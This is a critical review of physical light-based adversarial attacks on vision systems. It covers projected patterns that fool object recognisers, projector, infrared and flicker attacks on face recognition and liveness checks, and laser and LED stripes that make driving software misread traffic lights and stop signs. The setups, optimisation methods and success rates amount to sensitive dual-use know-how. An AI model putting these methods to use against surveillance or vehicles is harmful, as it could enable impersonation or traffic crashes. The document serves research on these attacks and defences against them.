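In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang include camera movement in the optimisation. Their program simulates the lit object from 18 viewpoints and computes one pattern for all of them.

The simulation uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged discs. Each disc has a position, orientation, size and opacity, along with a base colour and a roughness that determine how it reflects light. In simplified notation, a projector pixel with value $x$ changes the camera's image in three steps:

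$$L_{\text{in}} = \kappa * (G\,x^{\gamma_p}), \qquad L_{\text{out}} = f_r\, L_{\text{in}}\,(\omega \cdot n), \qquad \hat I = \mathrm{clamp}\big((L_{\text{out}} + L_{\text{amb}})^{1/\gamma_c},\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

First, the program converts the pixel value into light, using the projector's power $G$, brightness curve $\gamma_p$ and blur $\kappa$. Next, it multiplies that light by the surface's reflectance $f_r$ and by $\omega \cdot n$, which is largest when the light hits the surface head-on. Finally, it adds the ambient light $L_{\text{amb}}$ and applies the camera's brightness curve $\gamma_c$ and limits. The reflectance depends on the viewing direction, so the model can predict how a shiny surface will look from different sides.

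Han and colleagues fit this model to photographs from 18 positions, taken under plain and patterned light. The optimisation then starts from an even grey projection. In each of 30 rounds, the program renders all 18 views, passes them to three recognisers and averages the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \omega_k\, z_y^{(k)}(\hat I_i)$$

This method resembles expectation over transformation, with viewpoints reconstructed from a real scene instead of random tilts of a flat picture. As in CAPAA, the program alternates between strengthening the attack and making it less visible, but the choice between these steps now depends partly on the combination of view and recogniser where the attack does worst. The worst case affects only this choice. Because the loss is an average, large gains in easy views can offset a failure in a hard one.

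In their main test, Han and colleagues photographed each of five objects from 20 new, randomly chosen viewpoints. For an envelope, these ranged from 57 degrees to the left to 47 degrees to the right, and from 63 to 75 centimetres away. Because the distances were so similar, the test doesn't show how well the attack works from farther away. Two of the three recognisers, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt V2, are newer designs than those in the main CAPAA test.

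| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Colour change ($\Delta E$, untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58% | 7% | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| CAPAA | 57% | 19% | 1.6 |
| VIPA for one recogniser at a time | 67% | 22% | 1.5 |
| VIPA | 75% | 32% | 1.6 |

In this comparison, each SPAA pattern was apparently tested only on the recogniser it was made for, and CAPAA's advantage in untargeted attacks disappeared. VIPA beat both methods without a larger average colour change. Han and colleagues say its projections are consistently less visible, but the water jug was an exception, because VIPA's untargeted projections changed its colours more than CAPAA's did.

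Success varied widely between objects. Untargeted attacks worked in 63% of trials on a can of hair spray and 91% on a jersey. Targeted attacks got the jersey classified as a sweatshirt in 56% of trials, but a wardrobe classified as a barrel in only 18%. None of the methods could get a teddy bear classified as sunscreen. Han and colleagues attribute this to the large difference in appearance between such objects, but that can't be the whole explanation, since attempts to get a water jug classified as a coffeepot also worked in only 18% of trials.

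The untargeted success rates may be too high for every method. Han and colleagues treat the label that a recogniser gives most often under grey light as the true one. If the recogniser already gives a different label from some viewpoint, that error counts as a successful attack, and the results tables don't show how often this happens. Targeted rates are less affected, because a random error is unlikely to match the chosen label.

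The best evidence that several viewpoints help comes from a second experiment, on three new scenes, in which Han and colleagues changed only the number of viewpoints in the optimisation.

| Viewpoints in the optimisation | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 69% | 21% |
| 9 | 79% | 29% |
| 12 | 83% | 39% |
| 18 | 91% | 51% |

Untargeted success rose by 40 points, while the average colour change rose only from 1.45 to about 1.6. Success was still rising at 18 viewpoints, so more viewpoints might help. Han and colleagues chose 18 partly because the software that matches photographs from different positions can fail when given too many.

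### Is VIPA the first of its kind?

Han and colleagues call VIPA the first projector attack that is both view-invariant and classifier-agnostic, meaning it works from any viewpoint and against any recogniser. They support the claim by comparing VIPA with five earlier methods, but they leave out the stop-sign projections by Lovisotto and colleagues. Six years earlier, that group had optimised over random tilts and fooled their models from up to 30 degrees to either side in dim light. Han and colleagues also mark the method of Gnanasambandam and colleagues as not view-invariant, although its stop-sign pattern survived a 30-degree camera move in a single demonstration on a flat sign, where no part of the object could hide the light.

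Tolerance to viewpoint was therefore not new in 2026, and CAPAA had already optimised one pattern for several recognisers. Combining the two may well be new, but both terms overstate the result. Han and colleagues tested VIPA only on the three recognisers used to compute the pattern, whereas Li and colleagues tried four others. A quarter of VIPA's untargeted attacks and two thirds of its targeted ones failed.

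The method tolerates movement of the camera but not of the object or projector, which must stay in place from the first calibration photograph until the attack. Even a slight shift can spoil the alignment. Fitting the model takes about 15 minutes and computing the pattern another 30 to 45, so the attacker needs a long undisturbed period with the object. The attacker also needs the recognisers' weights. Accurate reconstruction is difficult for dark surfaces, which reflect too little light, and for objects such as potted plants, whose leaves hide one another from view.

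### One colour over the whole object

*Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, Shi and Tian, 2022) avoids most of the alignment problem by projecting a polygon of a single colour instead of a detailed pattern. The polygon is described by its corners, its red, green and blue values and its intensity. The attack is black-box and needs only the recogniser's predicted label and its confidence in the true label. A particle swarm search adjusts many candidate projections at once, moving each towards its own best settings so far and the best found by the whole group. The search also tests small random changes in position, brightness and colour.

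Hu and colleagues use four-sided polygons in simulation, but in the physical tests they cover the whole object with light. An evenly tinted object has no pattern to line up, so a small shift of the projector or camera changes little. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the simulated attack fooled ResNet50 in 97.6% of cases. With a real projector, all 74 indoor attempts succeeded, as did 82% of 112 attempts on an outdoor street sign. The design makes tolerance to viewpoint plausible, and Hu and colleagues say that the attack also works on a stop sign from various angles, but they give no success rates for those angles.

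An attacker who covers the whole object with light has less control, because only the colour and intensity can be adjusted. Hu and colleagues report only untargeted attacks, whereas VIPA's detailed patterns produced a chosen label in about a third of trials. The tint also has to be strong. In simulation, the success rate rose from 25% at an intensity of 0.1 to 74% at 0.4 and 98% at 0.8.

Colour choice mattered less than the method's name suggests. Of 27 colours, magenta did best in simulation, at 98%, and a medium grey did worst, at 78%. Grey has no hue, so much of the simulated effect must come from something other than hue, perhaps a loss of contrast. However, in tests by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, uniform light from a real projector did not fool most recognisers. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues blend the colour into the photograph without modelling the surface, as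 in the simulation of the laser line.

The physical photographs that fooled ResNet50 also fooled seven other recognisers in 91% to 100% of cases, compared with 53% to 82% in simulation. The physical rates are consistent with a set of only 23 photographs. As with the laser spots, the other recognisers might have misread some of the photographs even without the added light.

Hu and colleagues also tested a defence against an attacker who adapts to it, which Lovisotto and colleagues had not done. They retrained ResNet50 on 1.35 million tinted images, and it then labelled more than 90% of such images correctly. Searching for new projections against the retrained model still succeeded in 78% of cases but took about three times as many queries.

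None of the five teams tested a detector. Hu and colleagues leave detection to future work. Li and colleagues considered locating the object for the attack with the detector YOLO, but chose attention maps because a detector would have added complexity and possible errors. Their recognisers label the whole photograph, so light on the background can help change the label. In a system that detects an object and then crops the image around it, much of that light would fall outside the crop. A pattern that relies on the background could fail even from the camera position for which the attacker computed it.

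## Light projected onto faces

Face recognition systems crop the image around the face before comparing anything, so an attacker's pattern has to show up on the face. In most of these attacks, the face is the attacker's own. The attacker can therefore choose where to stand and how to hold their head, and can try again, whereas someone targeting a car from the roadside doesn't control the car. But faces are curved, move and vary in colour from person to person, and a guard may be watching.

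### Crossing the match threshold

The recogniser that recurs in these studies is FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015. It counts two photographs as the same person if the distance $d$ between their identity vectors is below a threshold $\tau$. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, define the attacker's two possible goals, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\text{dodging: } d\big(f(x+r), f(x)\big) > \tau \qquad\quad \text{impersonation: } d\big(f(x+r), f(y)\big) < \tau$$

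where $f$ gives a photograph's identity vector, $x$ is the attacker's photograph, $y$ the victim's and $r$ the change made by the light. Their threshold is 1.242. Suppose an attacker's new photograph is 0.6 away from their own stored one and 1.4 away from the victim's. To dodge, they have to raise the first distance by about 0.64. To impersonate the victim, they have to lower the second by only about 0.16, but the change has to be towards the victim's vector. A lower threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, so a success rate means little without the threshold behind it.

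### Fifty volunteers and a projector

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, projected computed patterns onto volunteers' faces in a room with fixed lighting. The attacker needs a photograph of the victim and some knowledge of the lighting where the system is installed. The researchers computed each pattern from one photograph of the victim and tested it against another, because an attacker would rarely have the photograph stored in the system.

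Nguyen and colleagues aligned the pattern by matching facial landmarks in the camera's and the projector's views. They fitted the colour correction to photographs of known colours projected onto a white background. This method ignores the skin's own reflectance, so the correction can only be approximate, and it should be least accurate on dark skin. They adjusted the projector's brightness and colour by hand where necessary, and they don't break down their results by skin tone.

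The pattern also has to survive small head movements. Expectation over transformation would run the recogniser on every simulated shift, rotation and change of size at each step, which is slow for an attacker who wants a pattern on the spot. Nguyen and colleagues instead blend the transformed photographs into one average face,

$$x_{\text{avg}} = w_0\,x + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} w_i\,T_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w_i = 1$$

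where each $T_i$ is one transformation and each $w_i$ its weight. They then optimise the pattern on this average and the original photograph together. With 100 transformations, each step needs two runs of the recogniser instead of 100. The shortcut has a cost, because a pattern that works on the average of many pictures needn't work on each of them.

In each attempt, the volunteer moved their head naturally for about 30 seconds. The attempt succeeded if any frame matched the victim at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 comparisons between different people.

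| Goal | FaceNet (white-box) | SphereFace (white-box) | Commercial system (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three other famous people | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not reported |
| Impersonate the five most similar people in a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not reported |
| Dodge | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The attacks on the commercial system used patterns computed on FaceNet, so that column measures cross-model transfer. The samples are small. Fifteen successes out of 25 are compatible with a true success rate of about 41% to 77%, and seven out of ten with about 40% to 89%.

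Counting one matching frame as a success is lenient, but it suits a phone or door that keeps trying until it finds a match. It also makes a chance match more likely. If the system compared 300 independent frames, a stranger with no light on their face would get through about 3% of the time. That is far too low to explain the results, although a run with the projector off would have been conclusive. The rule makes no sense for dodging, because a surveillance camera needs only one good frame to recognise someone. Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many frames had to fail for a dodging attempt to count as a success.

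Strong room lighting, extreme head positions, an unfocused projection or too much projected light could each defeat the attack. When the pattern covered most of the face, the system often failed to detect a face. Patterns confined to an area such as the cheeks or forehead worked better. Failing to be detected stops an attacker from unlocking a door but helps someone hide from a camera.

### Infrared spots under a cap

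Zhou and colleagues dodge face recognition by preventing face detection. Infrared LEDs under the peak of a cap light the wearer's face, which affects only cameras without an infrared filter. With enough light, the software that locates the eyes, nose and mouth finds no face to crop. In the test, one wearer turned his head in front of a camera for five seconds, and the software didn't find his face in any frame. The paper's 100% dodging rate therefore reflects a hiding attack on face detection. FaceNet, the recognition model, never received a crop, so the test didn't measure whether it would have recognised him.

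For impersonation, the system still has to find the face, so the wearer needs a few well-placed spots instead of a flood of light. The program chooses the position, size and brightness of up to five spots and one overall strength, 21 numbers in all. The attacker can't vary the colour but has to predict how the camera will record it. The camera recorded infrared as light purple, and the simulation keeps the measured ratio of red, green and blue.

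Aligning the spots on the face is much more demanding. Spots placed by eye hardly reduced the face-recognition distance between the wearer and the victim. A calibration program then compared the real spots with the computed ones and showed the wearer how to correct them. He made final adjustments while watching the distance on a screen. With up to ten minutes of tuning for each victim, he impersonated all four. The lights are attached to the cap, so they move with the head and need no tracking.

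All four victims already resembled the wearer by FaceNet's measure, with distances between 1.242 and 1.4. Zhou and colleagues also simulated the attack for three attackers, with victims from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public photo collection. It succeeded for 73% to 76% of victims in the same range of distances, about 47% at distances of 1.4 to 1.55, and between 14% and 19% at 1.55 to 1.7. The spots lowered the distance by 0.23 on average, enough to bring a distance of 1.4 below the threshold but not one of 1.6. The "over 70%" in the paper's abstract applies only to simulated attacks on the most similar victims.

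Resemblance to the target mattered less in the projector attack by Nguyen and colleagues than in the infrared attack by Zhou and colleagues. Nguyen's volunteers matched Rowan Atkinson about as often as they matched the people in a database who most resembled them. A projector can draw a detailed picture on a face, whereas the infrared attack's five purple spots give an attacker few ways to move an identity vector towards a particular person. The infrared attack may also be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the light on the skin was about 50% stronger than sunlight, so they didn't recruit a large group of volunteers.

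### Two frames that blend into one

VLA, a visible-light attack by Shen and colleagues (2019), alternates two projected patterns to hide the attack from people. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes them as a perturbation frame, which changes the face for the recogniser, and a concealing frame, which cancels the first frame's colours for human viewers. If the perturbation frame adds 60 units of red to a cheek and the concealing frame adds 60 each of green and blue, a person sees the average, a faint white, while a camera that captures only the perturbation frame records a red cheek.

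VLA needs more accurate colour than the infrared spots do, because its two frames have to cancel after reflecting off skin. It also depends on the camera's exposure, since a camera that collects light across both frames would blend them as the human eye does. It tolerates more misalignment than a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) explains that VLA groups nearby areas of similar colour into larger regions. A small shift then leaves most of each region where it should be.

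Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, list VLA's success rate against FaceNet as over 85%, but consider it hard to deploy because it needs special projection equipment and a new pattern for each face. Another way to avoid a conspicuous pattern is to change the lighting so that the face still looks naturally lit. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes one such method, ARA, which its creators tested physically with precise relighting hardware.

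### Face detection and face matching under one lamp

Fang and colleagues' attack uses an ordinary-looking room lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. A rolling-shutter camera records the flicker as light and dark stripes across the face, and slower flicker makes the stripes wider. The attack doesn't require a projected picture, accurate colour or alignment with facial features. Fang and colleagues measured its effect on both face detection and face matching.

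Wide projected stripes break up the eyes, nose and mouth. In photographs of three volunteers, they made the detector Dlib miss 93% to 98% of faces, depending on the width, and made MTCNN and RetinaFace miss all of them. Narrow stripes leave the face detectable but add false contours to its features. Recognisers often matched two different people as the same person when both had narrow stripes on their faces. With the narrower of the two widths reported, this happened in 89% of tests with Dlib's recogniser, 69% with ArcFace and 100% with FaceNet. With the other width, it happened in every test with all three.

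The attacker therefore has to choose between hiding the face and causing a false match, because the recogniser can only match a face that the detector has found. Fang and colleagues used the same lamp for both effects but didn't report detection and matching rates at the same stripe width. Their experiment can't show that a pattern made for one task works on the other, and the need for different widths suggests that it often won't.

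Fang and colleagues call the matching result dodging, but it also depends on the unusual assumption that the attacker controls the lighting both when the legitimate user registers and during the attack. Both photographs in their test carried stripes, which may have made the two vectors similar. The study doesn't compare a striped face with an ordinary stored photograph, as an attack on a system already in use would require.

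A filter that smooths out fine detail helped the detectors more than the recognisers. At moderate stripe widths it restored at least 93% of detections for Dlib and MTCNN but only 27% to 67% for RetinaFace, and at the two largest widths it restored none. It corrected 13% to 52% of matching errors.

### Liveness checks

Many systems also run a liveness check, which tries to confirm that the camera is seeing a living person and not a photograph, screen or mask. Projected light poses a problem for this check because the person under the light is alive and can blink or turn their head on request. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that checks designed for printed photographs and masks would be inadequate, but left testing this to future work.

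In *ProjAttacker* (CVPR 2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues address the same problem. They write that earlier attacks often failed liveness checks because masks cover the face, whereas projected light leaves it unobstructed. That is a sound reason to expect a projection to do better, but the abstract does not give ProjAttacker's pass rate.

ProjAttacker's pattern resembles a face, with eyes, eyebrows and a nose, so the attacker can line it up with the real features. Liu, Wei and colleagues also shift and rotate the pattern at random during optimisation, and they found alignment errors negligible in 50 physical tests (*Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker*, 2025). Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, they model colour by combining the projector's spectrum and daylight with the share of each wavelength that skin reflects. A small network then simulates the camera's processing, such as noise reduction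 and colour correction. But the model uses a single reflectance curve, for Asian skin, so other skin tones would probably need their own curves.

In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) address a related loss of accuracy. They account for the equipment's limited resolution and colour reproduction while computing the digital pattern, instead of correcting the finished pattern afterwards.

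The most direct recent claim about liveness checks comes from Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*. Their attacker places a sheet of glass in front of the camera so that it reflects a picture of the victim's face from a screen. The two faces overlap in the image, as in the Victorian stage illusion known as Pepper's ghost. The camera records

$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1-R)\,I_{\text{attacker}} + R\,I_{\text{ghost}}$$

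with $R$, the share of light that the glass reflects, at about 9%. For both faces to contribute equally, the displayed face has to be about ten times as bright as the real one. Its light never touches the attacker's skin, so unlike a projector, the screen needs no correction for skin colour.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that the attack got past five face matchers and three liveness detectors, with varying success. However, the "attacker" was a photograph on a laptop rather than a living person. Without the ghost, the liveness detectors apparently rejected fewer than 7% of these photographs. The researchers take this as evidence that the photographs were adequate substitutes for people, but it is better evidence that the detectors didn't work, since a liveness check should reject a face on a screen. The test doesn't show whether the ghost would get past a detector that can recognise a screen.

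### Infrared cameras and depth sensors

A system that uses only near-infrared light would be harder to fool with an ordinary projector. According to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), such systems are largely insensitive to changes in visible light and to make-up. They would still record infrared spots like those from the cap, though.

A depth sensor can reject a flat photograph. If it is used only as a liveness check, however, it will probably accept an attacker with a pattern projected onto their face, because the face is three-dimensional. The sensor offers more protection if the system also compares the face's shape with the registered person's. Li, Li and colleagues use light to attack this comparison as well in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*.

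Their targets use structured light, in which a projector casts striped patterns onto the face and a camera records how the face bends them. A common method projects the same stripes $N$ times, shifted a little each time, and calculates the position within a stripe, called the phase, at every pixel:

$$\varphi = \tan^{-1}\frac{\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I_n \sin(2\pi n/N)}{\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I_n \cos(2\pi n/N)}$$

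Here $I_n$ is the pixel's brightness in picture $n$. If the pixel's brightness in the four pictures is 150, 100, 50 and 100, the numerator is $100 - 100 = 0$ and the denominator is $150 - 50 = 100$, so the phase is 0. If an attacker adds 50 units of steady light to all four pictures, neither difference changes, so the phase stays at 0. If the extra light appears only in the second picture, the numerator becomes 50 and the phase rises to about 27 degrees, so the system calculates the wrong depth for that point on the face.

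Li and colleagues describe two attacks. In the phase-shifting attack, the attacker alters the stripes from the system's own projector, which hides the changes among normal patterns but requires control of the device. The phase-superposition attack needs only a second projector aimed at the face. It targets systems that use a neural network to estimate depth from a single striped picture, since they have no other pictures to cancel out steady light. To tolerate movement, the optimisation randomly rotates and shifts the reconstructed face. It also models how skin reflects light.

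The reported average success rates were 95% for dodging and 47% for impersonation, so depth sensing didn't stop this attack. Even with the ability to change the measured shape of a face, an attacker was about twice as likely to avoid recognition as to be taken for a chosen person.

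## Flickering light that the camera records as coloured stripes

Fang and colleagues' room lamp put stripes across faces because the camera had a rolling shutter. Most car cameras also have one, so an attacker can produce the same effect by shining a laser into the lens or lighting a road sign with flickering LEDs. The attacker sets the pattern by changing when the light is on rather than where it falls. The main difficulty is therefore matching the flicker to the camera's timing, which hardly mattered for a steady projection.

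### How a flash becomes a stripe

A rolling shutter exposes each row of the image at a slightly different time, whereas a global shutter exposes all the rows at once. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a camera in which each row's exposure starts 30 microseconds after that of the row above. The image has 1,088 rows, so the last row starts about 33 milliseconds after the first. In the main tests, each row's exposure lasted one millisecond.

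Suppose a light flashes for half a millisecond. A row records the flash if any part of its exposure overlaps it. The affected rows are therefore those that start in the millisecond before the flash or during it. With $t_e$ for the exposure, $p$ for the length of the flash and $t_r$ for the time between rows, the stripe's height is

$$h = \frac{t_e + p}{t_r} = \frac{1\text{ ms} + 0.5\text{ ms}}{0.03\text{ ms}} = 50\text{ rows}$$

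The stripe is strongest in the middle, where about 17 rows receive the whole flash, which lasts for half of their exposure. On each side, the effect fades to nothing over another 17 rows.

If the exposure is four milliseconds instead of one, the same flash spreads over 150 rows and fills at most an eighth of each row's exposure. The stripe is three times as tall and a quarter as strong relative to the rest of the scene. Neighbouring stripes also run together. Two rows that start half a millisecond apart share half of their exposure time at one millisecond but 87.5% at four, so a red flash followed by a blue one would come out mostly purple.

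How much this matters depends on the height of the target in the image. For a sign of height $H$ at distance $Z$, a lens of focal length $F$ and a sensor of height $S$ with $R$ rows, the sign covers

$$N = \frac{F\,H\,R}{Z\,S}$$

rows. With Guo and colleagues' camera, a sign 75 centimetres tall would cover about 94 rows at 32 metres, 150 at 20 metres and 300 at 10 metres. At 20 metres, the 50-row stripe crosses a third of the sign, while the 150-row stripe blurs over all of it.

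Stripes also drift unless the flicker is synchronised with the camera's frame rate. If the camera takes a frame every 33.3 milliseconds and the light pattern repeats every 33.2, the pattern starts 0.1 milliseconds earlier in each frame. The stripes climb by about three rows per frame, or 100 rows a second. Matching the two periods stops the drift, but the stripes appear at an unpredictable height because the attacker doesn't know when a frame begins.

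### Stripes at any height

In 2021, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, in *Invisible Perturbations*, turned the effect into an attack on recognisers. They lit objects with LEDs that flickered too fast for people to notice. In slightly simplified notation, they write the image as

$$I(x,y) = I_{\text{amb}}(x,y) + I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)\,g(y+\delta), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{t_y}^{t_y+t_e} f(t)\,dt$$

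where $I_{\text{amb}}$ is the image under ambient light and $I_{\text{sig}}$ is what the LEDs would add at full strength. The function $f(t)$ gives the LEDs' brightness over time, $t_y$ is the moment when row $y$ starts, and $\delta$ is the unknown offset between the light and the camera. For the half-millisecond flash, $g$ is 0.5 in the middle of the stripe.

$I_{\text{sig}}$ depends on the object's colour because the light reflects off the object, so the limits on recolouring red paint still apply. The attacker also has less control over the pattern's shape than with a projector, since the light can vary only from row to row of the image.

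Sayles and colleagues used expectation over transformation to find one flicker pattern that worked across random offsets, viewpoints and colour errors, without trying to synchronise the light with the camera. The same approach failed for a wide range of ambient light, so they computed separate patterns for different light levels and exposure times.

The recogniser, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different positions at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72% of 194 photographs at 1/750. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, which is consistent with the blurring calculation.

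The choice of "perfume" made the task easier, because Sayles and colleagues first ran an untargeted attack and then picked target labels that the model already tended towards. Even among the best three targets for each object, success in simulation ranged from 99% for getting a mug labelled as perfume to 35% for getting a rifle labelled as binoculars. They also judged each photograph separately, whereas a car films continuously, so a drifting pattern could produce several different wrong labels in a row.

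### One stripe over a traffic light

*Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the attack in which a laser shines into the camera lens and puts a coloured stripe over the traffic light in the image. The attacker wants the car's software to classify red as green, so that the car drives on, or green as red, so that it stops. They can't touch the car or the traffic light, but they can obtain the same model of camera, film the same junction and test stripes on a copy of the recognition software. They must also know the camera's frame rate.

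The car has to find the traffic light before it can read the colour. If the stripe makes the detector miss the light, the car won't read a false colour, and a map that lists traffic lights could reveal that the detector missed one. Yan and colleagues therefore looked for stripes that still let the detector find the light.

The researchers tried stripes of many heights and positions on the detector YOLOv4. The detector's confidence barely changed when a stripe covered the whole traffic light, but dropped sharply when it covered only part, perhaps because the stripe's edge broke up the light's outline. In a separate test, very tall stripes also reduced confidence. They settled on a stripe one and a half times as tall as the light.

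However, their formula for the length of the laser pulse leaves out the exposure time. For a traffic light 60 rows tall, the intended stripe is 90 rows tall. With a one-millisecond exposure and 30 microseconds per row, the stripe would be about 33 rows taller. This may explain some of the missed lights in their tests.

Colour recognition is a separate problem, because a stripe can add light but can't turn off the lit lamp. In an invented example, a lit red lamp has RGB values of 240, 40, 30, and the dark lamps below it have values of 20, 20, 20. A green stripe adds 10, 200, 20. The red lamp becomes 250, 240, 50, which is yellow, and the dark lamps become 30, 220, 40, which is green. The recogniser receives an image with a yellow lamp above green ones, and could label the traffic light yellow or green.

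Yan and colleagues search for effective stripes by simulating them on recorded images. For each colour channel $X$, the simulated value is

$$X_{\text{attacked}} = \min\{X_{\text{original}} + I\,q_X,\; 255\}$$

where $I$ is the laser's strength at that point of the image and $q_X$ is the sensor's sensitivity to the laser's colour in that channel. The strength varies across the stripe, because a laser that enters from the left is brighter on the left. The simulation also adds bright specks like those from a worn lens.

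A program tries every combination on a grid of colours, directions and strengths, and keeps those that make the recogniser output the colour the attacker wants. The researchers chose this simple search over gradient descent because many combinations work. In one test, 23% of the combinations succeeded for a green stripe and 10% for a red one.

They then simulated the attack on 248 red and 250 green lights from a public collection of driving images. With the best settings for each light, 18% of the red lights were recognised as green and 34% of the green ones as red. The best single settings for all images achieved 14.5% and 26.8%, so tuning the stripe to each light added less than eight percentage points in either case. Tuning seemed to matter more with a real laser. On green lights, the program's settings worked in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 20 for settings that a volunteer guessed.

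### Two systems, five cameras

For the stationary tests, Yan and colleagues filmed a real traffic light with five cameras and ran two recognition systems on the images. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, uses one model to find the light and another to classify its colour. The second system, written for the Nexar traffic-light challenge, does both in one step. The table shows how often each system reported the colour the attacker intended.

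| Camera | Apollo, red to green | Apollo, green to red | Nexar, red to green | Nexar, green to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type linked to Tesla | 32% | 73% | 28% | 99% |
| First dashcam | 32% | 17% | 15% | 64% |
| Second dashcam | 15% | 39% | 1% | 21% |
| Phone | 4% | 32% | 60% | 45% |
| Development board | 17% | 47% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 20% | 42% | 21% | 66% |

The paper's headline rates of 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red are the Tesla-type camera's averages over the two systems. The green-to-red rate is the highest average for any camera, but the phone has a higher red-to-green average, at 32%. The text also gives an overall green-to-red rate of 45%, but the rates in the paper's table average 54%.

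Some cells are based on few examples. The red-to-green rate for the development board and Apollo, 17.39%, fits 4 successes out of 23, although the researchers planned 120 arrangements of the light for each colour and camera. The differences between cameras are large, but individual cells are too uncertain to rank the cameras.

The stripe often made the system miss the traffic light. Apollo missed 33% of red lights and 36% of green ones on average, and the Nexar system missed 48% and 33%. With the development board, the Nexar system missed every red light under a green stripe but read every green light as red under a red stripe. The colour of the stripe can thus affect whether the system misses the light or misreads its colour, even with the same camera and software.

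The attack succeeded less often as the traffic light moved farther from the camera, and missed lights became more common. When the laser shone from the right, lights on the left of the image tended to keep their true colour because the stripe was weaker there. Most successful attacks had the laser within 45 degrees of the camera's viewing direction.

### From the roadside at a moving car

Keeping the laser on the lens is harder when the car is moving, so Yan and colleagues first put the laser inside the car. They drove at 5 to 20 kilometres an hour near a traffic light and fooled Apollo over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials. The longest false readings lasted more than a second.

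Next, one researcher stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and tracked the camera with the laser by hand. The paper reports that the laser light reached the camera continuously in 77 of 88 trials, but it also gives the rate as 89.8%, which would mean 79 trials. Apollo read red as green in 16 of 38 trials (42%) and green as red in 9 of 50 (18%). The attack can work from more than 40 metres away, but it failed in most of these trials.

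Green to red was the easier change on average in the stationary tests, but the harder one in these roadside trials. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower overall rate to unsteady aim, but that doesn't explain why only the green-to-red rate fell so far. The stationary results don't reliably predict which mistake a moving car would make.

The researchers then replayed their best results as colour changes of a virtual traffic light in a driving simulator. The simulated car began to brake or move off less than half a second after the change, and in some runs it drove through a red light and collided with other traffic. This shows that a false colour could cause a crash in Apollo, but not how often a real attack would cause one.

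The stripe's position is still largely random, because the attacker gets no feedback from the camera. In an image of 960 rows, a 90-row stripe at a random height would completely cover a 60-row traffic light about 3% of the time. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly. At one row per frame and 30 frames a second, it would cover the light for about one second in every 32, so a car may pass the junction before the light is covered.

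Köhler and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, also shone a laser into the lens, but they spread stripes over the whole image to make the detector miss as many objects as possible. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, certain patterns overlaid on recorded images hid up to 75% of objects, and in a driving simulator the attack delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Such a pattern doesn't have to line up with any one object, whereas faking a traffic-light colour requires a stripe that covers the light and leaves it detectable.

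### LEDs that keep time with the car

Guo and colleagues' GhostStripe is an object-side attack that uses LEDs beside a road sign to light its surface. To a driver, the sign only looks a little brighter. The attacker needs the camera's specifications, its exposure time under the current light, a device that tracks the approaching car and a copy of the recogniser. If they have the recogniser's weights, they can compute the flicker by gradient descent. Otherwise, they use its answers and confidence scores to search among patterns of five to ten equal stripes.

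The attacker wants the wrong label to stay the same from frame to frame, because a car could treat a constantly changing label as a fault. The LEDs repeat their pattern once per frame to stop the stripes from drifting, but the sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. In the earlier example, it grows from 94 rows at 32 metres to 300 rows at 10 metres. The pattern has to last for $N t_r + t_e$, so its length must increase from about 3.8 to 10 milliseconds. The tracker measures the car's distance, and the controller uses it to adjust the pattern's length and starting time.

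Guo and colleagues built two versions of the attack. GhostStripe1 needs no access to the car. Its stripes stay still on the sign but at a random height, so the attacker can't choose which wrong label the sign gets. GhostStripe2 lets the attacker choose, but someone, perhaps a dishonest mechanic, must first fit a small sensor to the camera's power cable. The sensor detects a change in current at each frame and signals the LEDs by radio. In the laboratory, this placed a stripe within six rows of the intended height.

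The researchers drove a car towards a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour on partly cloudy days. Their recogniser, an older convolutional network trained on German signs, made no errors on their footage without the attack. The table gives average shares of frames, and its GhostStripe results assume the attacker knows the recogniser's weights. The last column counts only frames given the most common wrong label or, for GhostStripe2, the label the attacker chose, "priority road".

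| Attack | Any wrong label | One particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | at least 89.5% in every drive | 83.2% |

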